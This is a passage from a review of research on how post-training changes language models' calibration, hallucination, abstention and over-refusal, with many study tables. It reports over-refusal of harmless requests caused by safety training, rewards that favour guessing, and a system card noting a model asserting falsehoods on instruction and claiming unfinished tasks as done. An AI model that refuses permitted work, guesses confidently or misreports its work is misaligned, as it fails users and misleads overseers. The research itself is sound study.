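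The conflicting accuracy figures are a more serious problem for the claim that knowledge stays the same. Accuracy falls by about 8 to 11 points in every pair in the main comparison, but rises by 9 to 15 points for the models included in the breakdown by dataset. If the main figures are right, the post-trained models lost facts or the ability to recall them, and some near-certain errors are new mistakes rather than old ones with a higher probability. If the breakdown is right, the models gave more correct answers while becoming overconfident.

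Scoring mistakes probably don't explain the near-certain errors. Two annotators checked 500 of them without knowing which model had produced each one, and confirmed that 98.6% were false. They didn't check the other answers, so the question of accuracy remains open. It would help to know how often each post-trained model gave the same wrong answer as its base model.

### Multiple-choice questions

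Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that calibration worsened after post-training even though accuracy improved. They tested six matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D.

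Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points after post-training, from 68.1% to 71.8%, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points, from 6.2 to 19.3. The increase in ECE was only about 2 points in the largest Llama model but 32 points in the smallest Gemma model. Switching to the chat format raised average accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

The chat format therefore accounted for about a sixth of the total rise in ECE, a much smaller share than in the test by Huang and colleagues. The type of question may explain the difference. On MMLU, the model chooses from four options, and its confidence depends on a single letter. On PopQA and TriviaQA, it must recall and write out a name, so the prompt can change the length and wording of the answer as well as its content.

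Multiple-choice questions measure confidence more cleanly than open questions but test knowledge less well, because a model may recognize the right answer in a list even if it can no longer recall it unaided. A model can therefore improve on MMLU while getting worse on open questions.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, provide the clearest cases of confidence changing while accuracy stays nearly the same. After post-training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU went from 71.8% to 71.7%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its ECE rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points. The paper compared three matched pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests, and ECE based on answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons.

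But when the models stated their confidence as a number, calibration improved in six of the nine. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 82.2% right both before and after post-training. The base model was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 49.2%. Post-training raised this to 90.4%, which reduced the model's ECE on this measure from 33.0 to 8.5 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was generally worse after post-training, but they used a harder test. They asked about all four options separately, three of which are always wrong, rather than only about the model's chosen answer. The confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but when the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked.

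The total was lower, between about 135% and 243%, when a user's message supplied the same answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an "ownership bias". Moving a single answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised the model's confidence in it by 16 to 27 points on average. The effect was smaller on open questions, and it also appeared in GPT-5.2. The model and the answer were the same in both cases, so the extra confidence can't reflect extra knowledge. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic confidence estimate.

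### Recovering the base model's confidence

If post-training mostly affects confidence, the base model's probabilities should still help judge the assistant's answers. Tan and colleagues tested this by having each post-trained model write an answer, then calculating the average probability its base model gave to the same tokens. This method left the answers, and therefore their accuracy, unchanged.

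| Post-trained model | ECE on TriviaQA, own probabilities | ECE on TriviaQA, base model's probabilities | ECE on Natural Questions, own | ECE on Natural Questions, base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 3.1 | 45.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 31.6 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 21.2 | 2.7 | 44.0 | 23.0 |

This removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and roughly half on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. The base models were therefore also overconfident in many of their Natural Questions answers.

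Tan and colleagues got similar results without running the whole base model. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, then calculated probabilities from the mapped state. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error was 3.9 points. The post-trained model therefore seems to keep much of the information needed for good calibration, even though its output probabilities don't reflect it.

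Other experiments also support this view. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a pattern of activity associated with confidence in base models can still raise or lower the stated confidence of their post-trained versions. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Mistral-7B's internal activations to separate near-certain right answers from near-certain errors. In a late layer, the AUROC was 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 after ten passes of DPO.

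### How errors escape detection

Higher confidence matters most in systems that use confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose a system accepts any answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.95 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Suppose also that the model gives the same answers to 100 test questions before and after post-training, and 40 of them are wrong.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
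|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers sent to the reviewer | 39 | 25 |
| Wrong answers accepted without review | 1 | 15 |

Post-training has added no wrong answers, but 14 errors that the reviewer would have seen now reach the user.

The developer could undo this if post-training raised every probability but kept the answers in the same order, because a higher threshold would then catch the same errors as before. Rescaling the probabilities can also help. Tan and colleagues used questions with known answers to adjust Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities, which reduced its ECE on TriviaQA from 17.3 to 2.3 points.

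If the ranking of answers by confidence gets worse, changing the threshold cannot fully restore it. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers to each question and measuring how much they varied. On TriviaQA, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. The gap arose partly because the chat model was more sensitive to wording. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 but barely changed the base model's.

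Post-training can also improve how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that instruction tuning made DeepSeek-Coder more certain of programs that failed their tests. But before tuning, the model tended to be more certain of failing programs than of working ones, and afterwards it ranked working programs higher slightly more often than not, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

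Even when a model's confidence ranks its answers better than chance, discarding the least confident ones may remove few of the remaining errors. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 74.6% of the post-trained Mistral-7B's near-certain answers were right. Discarding the least confident fifth raised this only to 77.7%.

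## The view that post-training reduces hallucination

Developers can discard a model's low-confidence answers, which leaves the model itself unchanged, but they can also train it to make fewer errors. On this view, post-training is mainly a remedy for hallucination, which begins in pretraining.

Pretraining leaves a model in the habit of answering by default. People write "I don't know" when they lack an answer themselves, so web text can't teach a model to recognize when it lacks one. Post-training can use the model's own responses, so it can teach the model to abstain, to drop a common misconception or to make better use of facts it already has. The lower bound on hallucination from Kalai and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it no longer constrains a model that isn't calibrated.

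Ordinary post-training already reduces hallucination to some extent. In Tülu 3, SFT and DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, although RLVR then lowered it. Methods designed to reduce hallucination have larger effects but also drawbacks.

### Letting accuracy decide which response wins

People don't always prefer the more accurate of two responses. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of annotators who might prefer a confident, elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to favour the wrong answer. Their method, F-DPO, puts accuracy ahead of the original preference when the two conflict.

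The researchers started from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated, with instructions to count vague or unverifiable responses as hallucinated. To get more false responses, they had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers. If the preferred response in a pair was false and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contained one factual and one false response, 15,000 contained two factual responses, and 10,000 contained two false ones.

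They also changed the loss. As before, let Δ be how far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The F-DPO loss on a pair is

−ln σ(β(Δ − λd))

where d is 1 if only the rejected response is false and 0 if the two are equally accurate. With d = 0, this is ordinary DPO. With d = 1, the model has to widen the gap by a further λ, which the researchers set to 100, to reach the same loss.

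Suppose β is 0.1. When βΔ reaches 4, the slope of the ordinary loss has shrunk to about 0.018β, so the pair hardly affects training any more. Under F-DPO, the slope for a true–false pair at that point is still 0.998β, so the model keeps learning from differences in accuracy long after it has nearly stopped learning from differences in style. If Huang and colleagues are right about why DPO raises confidence, this continued learning could also make the model overconfident, but Chaduvula and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

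The paper tests F-DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It calls them "base models", but all seven had already been instruction-tuned. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Hallucination rate at the start | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
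| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than DPO on every model, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had at the start. Preference optimization can therefore raise or lower hallucination depending on which responses it favours. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they have more knowledge to draw on. That doesn't explain why Gemma-2-9B, which started at the same hallucination rate as Qwen2.5-14B, barely improved.

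Swapping the misordered pairs and changing the loss each reduced hallucination. In Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 3.6% with the swap alone, 3.2% with the new loss alone, and 0.8% with both. The new loss can work without the swap because d is −1 for a pair whose preferred response is false. The loss on that pair starts close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model initially chose the true answer from several options 50.0% of the time. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 47.2%, and SFT on factually correct responses lowered it to 39.3%. F-DPO, which compares true responses with false ones, raised it to 58.5%.

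The gains were much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of four models and raised that of three. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved the most on the Skywork prompts, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The starting rates were low, so there was little room to improve, but these results don't support the researchers' claim that F-DPO "consistently reduces hallucination" on prompts unlike its training data.

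The accuracy score also seems to depend on whether a response is ethical. One prompt asked for a guide to breaking the encryption on a government agency's internal communications. GPT-4o-mini gave a response that went along with the request 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical actions, and gave a refusal 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so F-DPO may have taught the models to satisfy this particular grader. However, its scores for a sample of outputs correlated strongly with human judgments, at 0.8.

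### Rewarding correct abstention

F-DPO teaches a model to prefer true statements but not specifically to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions and explain why they can't be answered. In one example, a problem gives enough information to find x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A hallucinating model invents a value for y. A better reply is that the model doesn't know, and the best reply also explains that y is undefined.

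Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another model that had already been instruction-tuned. They first applied SFT on 4,600 examples from the datasets behind *AbstentionBench*, with reasoning and replies written by DeepSeek-V3. They then applied GRPO on mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Each response earned one point for following the required format, plus a score that depended on the question.

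| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model judged whether the explanation matched a reference.

Suppose a model assigns probability p to a question having an answer, and would find that answer half the time if it exists. Answering earns p/2 on average. Abstaining with the right explanation earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is better only when p is below 0.4. Without the penalty for needless abstention, abstaining would earn 1 − p and be better whenever p is below about 0.67.

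Under the Abstain-R1 reward, when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. The model learns to spot faulty questions, but it also learns never to admit ignorance about an answerable one. Kalai and colleagues recommend the opposite, penalizing wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance. If a model were trained with the Abstain-R1 reward on questions about birthdays it didn't know, it would score higher by guessing than by saying so.

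Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from their other results and include any unusable responses.

| Version of the 3B model | Answerable: right | Answerable: needless abstention | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| Starting model, with worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 26.4% | 59.2% |
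| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 34.2% | 65.1% |
| Both stages | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% |
| Both stages, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 32.0% | 4.4% |

The starting model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Either training stage alone reversed this. SFT mattered more for the explanations. With reinforcement learning alone, the model abstained and correctly explained what was wrong on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full method.

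The last row is the strongest evidence that post-training can reduce hallucination. Without unanswerable questions in the training data, abstention fell to 4.4%, below the starting model's rate. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* had shown the same dependence in larger models. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove or teach abstention, depending on the questions and rewards a developer chooses.

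The improvement was this large partly because most of the test questions came from the same datasets as the SFT examples, and the researchers prepared both in the same way. On two benchmarks that the model had not trained on, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by much less, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware.

The second row of the table suggests that the starting model could already recognise many unanswerable questions. A prompt with five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention by almost 50 points without any training. For this model, training may have mostly turned an existing ability into default behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the same kind of prompt greatly improved the model's explanations but didn't raise abstention, which went from 47.2% to 45.9%.

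### Needless abstention

A model that learns to abstain may also abstain on questions it could have answered. Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from the starting model's 48.8% to 57.2% and needless abstention rose by only 1.6 points. The model trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison, because the starting model had none of this extra training. That model got 67.5% right and almost never abstained.

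In that comparison, abstention training removed about ten right answers and about ten wrong ones per hundred answerable questions. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the two models score almost the same on those questions, 34.8 and 35.5. The abstaining model scores higher overall once slightly more than 1% of users' questions are unanswerable, because it makes far fewer errors on those. If wrong answers aren't penalized, as on most benchmarks, it never scores higher.

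The penalty for needless abstention gives developers some control over this trade-off. Removing it raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 82.4%, but the model also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. With a half-point penalty, the model declined 63.9% of unanswerable questions and 22.8% of answerable ones. Both results were slightly worse than with the full penalty, so the trade-off doesn't change steadily as the penalty increases.

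Adding more SFT examples instead of using reinforcement learning had a similar drawback. Liang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning for the reinforcement learning problems too, then trained a version of the model on all the examples. This version abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, but also on 24.1% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 47.1%.

Liang and colleagues cite two earlier groups that met the same trade-off, Yang and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues (2024). Both trained models to abstain on questions beyond their knowledge. The models became more accurate on the questions they answered, but gave fewer right answers overall. Liang and colleagues also say that models that learn to abstain through SFT alone tend to give formulaic replies, and that rewording a question can change whether they abstain.

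Needless abstention is avoidable, however. With reinforcement learning alone, the Abstain-R1 model reduced its rate of needless abstention to 12.5%, from 18.8% in the starting model, while abstaining on 65.1% of unanswerable questions. It gave more right answers, but also slightly more wrong answers to answerable questions, as might be expected from a reward that favours guessing on them.

Abstention training might also make a model refuse harmless requests, if it learns a general habit of declining. Liang and colleagues tested only whether questions had answers, so their results can't show whether this happens. Chaduvula and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the helpfulness of answers to AlpacaEval's general prompts, where a flat refusal should score badly. The share of inadequate answers fell in four of the seven models and rose by at most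 two points in the others, so F-DPO probably didn't cause widespread refusals of ordinary requests.

Requests that merely sound improper are a harder test. In one example from Chaduvula and colleagues, a user asks for playful advice on settling a divorce without attracting the attention of lawyers or the authorities. The model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a mock adventure guide. The F-DPO model warned about proceeding without legal guidance, then outlined the process, keeping some of the playful style but stressing openness and legality. GPT-4o-mini gave the adventure guide 1 out of 10 for factuality because it "promotes illegal and unethical behavior". If GPT-4o-mini also marks borderline topics as factual errors when it labels training data, accuracy training could teach excessive caution.

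### Factual errors in current models

A developer's newest model doesn't always abstain more than the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results without web search on the public part of AA-Omniscience, the factual test by Jackson and colleagues. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 differed from o1 in the same way.

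Mythos 5.1's net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model's. If the score is an average per question, as its size suggests, Mythos 5.1 got at least 57% of the questions right and at most 21.5% wrong. Models with the same net score can have different error rates. A model that gets 65% right and 8% wrong scores 0.57, as does one that gets 75% right and 18% wrong.

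A model can lead in knowledge and still guess too often. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and for the overall index. But it ranked 15th for how often it abstains, rather than answering wrongly, when it doesn't have the right answer.

Other kinds of falsehood changed in different directions. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 misreported the contents of files and messages significantly less often than earlier models, and less often claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. But it was more likely to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer instructed it to. In its reasoning, it identified these claims as false and treated them as low-harm. More knowledge or abstention training wouldn't obviously fix this, since the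 model wasn't guessing.

The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only the model's performance in cases flagged by users. Users presumably flag conversations in which something went wrong, so an error rate on such cases would be a poor guide to how often the model errs in general and couldn't be compared with a score on AA-Omniscience.

Figures like these can't show which training stage caused a change. Anthropic ran its factual tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, after both pretraining and post-training. A new model that learned more facts in pretraining would give more right answers and abstain less. So would one that post-training had made readier to guess, because some of the extra guesses would be right. Both changes could also occur at once, and the comparison with Mythos 5 would look much the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos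 5.2* (2026) introduced the next version in November, and a comparison of the finished models would have the same limitation.

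## The view that safety training creates over-refusal

In its simplest form, safety training adds examples of harmful requests being refused to the SFT data. Later stages can also reward refusals or use comparisons that rank them higher. On this view, the model learns too broad a rule and refuses harmless requests as well.

### Varying the amount of safety data

The earliest evidence comes from experiments that changed the amount of safety data and little else. In *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its second family of open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the responses safer without lowering average helpfulness scores. False refusals of ordinary requests rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight, which a developer testing only those requests would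 hardly have noticed. On 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sound unsafe, the rate ranged from 15% to 27%, again rising with the amount of safety data.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples made the model much safer. Versions trained on 100 or 300 of them showed little over-refusal, but the version trained on 2,000 refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

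Many later studies measure over-refusal with XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, written by hand to share words or phrasing with harmful requests. One type uses words with two meanings, as in "kill a Python process". XSTest also includes harmful prompts for contrast, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

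*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Bianchi experiment on three newer base models, training them on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B refused 21% of XSTest's harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 27% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 34%.

In the first two experiments, only the amount of safety data changed, so the extra refusals must come from that data. This is good evidence that safety training can create over-refusal, but it doesn't explain why a refusal learned for one request spreads to another. Researchers proposed four overlapping explanations in 2026.

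### Similar gradients

A training step changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. If x is a harmful prompt paired with a refusal, and x′ is some other prompt, a small step on x changes the log-probability of refusing x′ by roughly

η · ⟨∇ log p(refusal | x′), ∇ log p(refusal | x)⟩

where η is the learning rate and each gradient ∇ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that refusal more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′. Kaplan and colleagues explained the forgetting of facts in much the same way, with similar place names in the role of similar prompts.

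Lu and colleagues estimated a version of this similarity for the first token of the response, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training, so the model didn't learn to tell them apart as it learned to refuse. Because the measure gives the strength of the connection between two prompts but not its direction, it can't by itself show that training on one makes refusal of the other more likely. But the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt rose together. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusal also reached about 10% on an ordinary prompt early in training, before falling back.

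To test the explanation, they first trained the model to give 500 harmful prompts different internal representations from XSTest's 250 harmless ones at a middle layer. This substantially reduced the gradient similarity. They then applied the same safety training as before.

For comparison, they trained other models without the extra stage and instead added the XSTest prompts directly to the SFT data. The table shows how often each version answered harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a larger, automatically generated test that they kept out of training.

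| Model | Harmless prompts answered, ordinary safety training | Same, look-alikes added to SFT | Same, separation stage first | Safe responses to harmful prompts, ordinary training | Same, separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The separation stage worked better than only adding the look-alikes in all three models, which suggests that the reduced similarity helped, not just the extra data. Safety hardly changed in the two larger models, but their responses became slightly worse, with an automatic judge preferring them to those of the ordinary version only 46% of the time. The gains on XSTest itself, such as from 66% to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, are weaker evidence because the models had trained on those prompts.

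Lu and colleagues conclude that the similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes comes from pretraining. If so, models learn to refuse from safety data, but what they learned earlier determines which harmless prompts they also refuse.

### Harmless wording as a cue

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that over-refusal comes from the wording of the training examples. Most harmful requests consist largely of harmless words. For example, someone who asks for help making a video of fake customer testimonials also uses the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If the model is trained to refuse this request, it may associate refusal with those phrases as well as with the fraud.

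To isolate these cues, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The researchers tested these prompts on an existing version of Llama 3 that had been trained not to refuse.

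The safety training minimised a weighted loss:

loss = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with answers)

| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training, α = 1 | Refused after training, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
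| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The column for α = 1 is weak evidence about cues, because the model saw no harmless requests in training and may have learned to refuse everything. In the last column, which is more informative, the model refused less often as the prompts moved further from the harmful originals, although it still refused almost half of the most distant ones. Rewording alone made almost no difference, so the cue seems to be the content of the request more than its exact words.

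If a model has learned to associate harmless wording with refusal, examples that pair the same wording with helpful answers should weaken that association. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety training | After, with Alpaca | After, with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
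| Refused: harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: Koala, general conversation | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Not refused: harmful SORRY-Bench prompts | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented many refusals with about a ninetieth as much harmless data, but the model also answered more harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but none of their SFT figures show this. The model still refused more than half of the hardest harmless prompts.

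The comparison also started from a model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which made it far more restrictive than those Lu and colleagues produced with a similar amount of Alpaca data. The matched examples would probably help less in a less extreme case.

Two further results support the role of matching. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with versions missing one detail, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and they reached 60% when several details were missing. The pattern also held beyond SFT, in a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded refusals of harmful requests. The model trained this way refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts when the harmless data came from Alpaca, and 57.1% when the harmless data was matched.

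### Stock refusal sentences

Safety examples also tend to have very similar responses. Most begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated the stock sentence from the reasons to see which causes over-refusal.

They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusal between conditions. A response that gives only reasons, with no apology, still declines the request. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on such responses replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, while the model trained on both apologies and reasons refused.

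| Refusals in the training data | XSTest harmless prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Same, Mistral-7B | Harmful prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Same, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

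The harmful prompts in the table come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct requests for harmful help. Removing the stock sentence raised Llama's compliance with harmless prompts by 32 points and with the harmful ones by 4. On prompts designed to trick a model into helping, the versions with and without the stock sentence were about equally safe.

The position of the sentence matters because a model writes from left to right. If every refusal starts the same way, the model can lower its training loss by deciding whether to refuse as it writes the first token, perhaps based on a single alarming word. Kim and Kim examined which words most affected the response to 79 XSTest prompts. In the model trained on reasons only, a word relevant to the meaning had the most influence for 78 of them. In the model trained on both parts, this was true for only 7, and a risky-sounding word had the most influence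 for 48.

Even a stock sentence that doesn't express refusal can have this effect. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety example, Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, close to the 39% it answered with a real refusal sentence. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance to 55%. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal, whatever its content.

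In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to training examples that contained one of five words, such as "shoot", and left only reasons in the other refusals. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to most other prompts changed little. Prompts about money were an exception, because most of the drop in answers to them was not specific to the word. The model answered 60% of harmless prompts about money before the change, 36% when the sentence accompanied "money", and 42% when it accompanied any of the other four words.

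The same effect appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave the base models five example exchanges in the prompt, two of them refusals. Llama answered 52% of the harmless prompts when those refusals contained both a stock sentence and reasons, and 81% when they contained only reasons. The stock sentence may therefore have its effect partly because base models already tend to continue patterns, which fine-tuning then makes permanent.

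### Unequal pulls on the same prompt

These results suggest an easy remedy for over-refusal, which is to train models on helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why models may still refuse such prompts after this training.

Their explanation starts from the model's preference for refusing a harmless prompt, defined as log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer). A training step on harmful examples changes this preference by about

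η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩

Here g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples, g_refuse is the gradient the harmless prompt would produce if its training response were a refusal, and g_help is the gradient it would produce if that response were a helpful answer. The preference for refusal rises whenever g_harm overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_help.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it did. The gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up along a few directions, while the gradients from harmless prompts pointed in more varied directions. Chen and colleagues relate the similarity among harmful examples to the repetitiveness of refusals, which fits the findings on stock sentences.

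They also plotted the model's internal representations. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. This evidence is weaker because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that the model still uses.

Their method finds the ten main directions among the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates on harmless look-alikes. It also pushes the representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart, much as Lu and colleagues did. They trained each model on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes, then measured how often it answered harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench.

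| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT on the same data | First part only | Second part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 62% | 58% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20% | 59% | 70% | 66% | 73% |

The full method did best in every case, and the models stayed at least as safe on JailbreakBench's harmful prompts as before. But for the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary SFT. Training on a hundred look-alikes with helpful answers reversed much of the over-refusal left by Meta's training. The same approach helped little in two of Lu and colleagues' three models, perhaps because they trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues took both their training and test prompts from OR-Bench, without overlap, so their training examples matched the test more closely.

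The intervention also doesn't directly test the proposed cause. To preserve safety, it leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged and alters the updates on the look-alikes, so the harmful examples still push the model towards refusal. Because all three models were already finished assistants, the experiment is better evidence of how to repair over-refusal than of how it first arose.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the earlier separation method on their data. It beat ordinary SFT on OR-Bench in all three models but did worse on XSTest in two of them. Separating representations may therefore help less reliably than the original results suggest.

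### Refusals at successive stages

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested models saved after each stage of a developer's own training, whereas the experiments on mechanisms use small training sets built for the purpose. The researchers gave the models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, often asking them to answer as a person from one of those countries.

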